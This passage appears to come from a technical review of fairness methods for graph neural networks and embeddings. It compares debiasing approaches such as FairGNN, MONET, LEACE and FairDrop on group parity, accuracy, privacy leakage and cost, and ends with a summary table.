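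FairGNN, edge weighting and fair learning aimed at demographic parity reduced the differences between groups most while keeping reasonable accuracy. Filtering and projection lost a lot of accuracy. Two of the three best methods and one of the two worst were adversarial. FairGNN did particularly well with the standard graph convolutional network, reducing unfairness without a noticeable loss of accuracy. Combining FairGNN with edge weighting gave the best overall results for that network on the NBA graph.

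These findings conflict with several of the comparisons above, and none of the tests is neutral. Edge weighting extends FairWalk, an earlier method that the same three researchers helped to develop. Surma and colleagues also describe MONET's projection as a penalty added to the loss, whereas the original is an exact subtraction, so they may have tested a weaker version. They published most results as charts and didn't test link prediction.

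They also report that fairer predictions did not ensure privacy. Probes recovered the hidden attribute about equally well with every method, even when the predictions had become nearly equal between groups. Adversarial training also had little overall effect on how well a probe could infer a different attribute, such as a Pokec user's gender when the method was hiding region.

The table compares the methods on the points that matter most when choosing between them. "Linear" means the guarantee covers only probes such as logistic regression.

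| Method | What it removes | Guarantee | Attributes with many values | Cost | Tested on links? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Whatever the discriminator finds | None in a real training run | Weak signal for rare values | Repeated discriminator updates and much tuning | Yes |
| MONET | Linear association with the attribute | Exact, linear | Possible but untested | About 23% more training time | Only finding similar films |
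| LEACE | Differences between group averages | Exact, linear | Yes, but may delete a dimension per extra value | One calculation after training | No |
| DeBayes | Each person's rate of links to each group | None against probes | Yes, tested with 21 | Slow, and failed on large graphs | Yes |
| Unbiased Graph Embedding | Average effect of the attribute on links | Correct on average if its model of the graph is right | Estimates become unreliable | Weights calculated once | Yes |
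| Biased negative samples | Average effect of the attribute on links | Only for patterns in the negative samples | Up to 20 groups, but no figures | Very little | Yes, but no figures |
| FairDrop | Some links within groups | None | Yes, at no extra cost | Very little | Yes |
| FairProp | Differences between group averages | Exact for averages, with a loose bound on the parity gap | Possible, but link tests used two groups | One shift per round | Yes, on citations |
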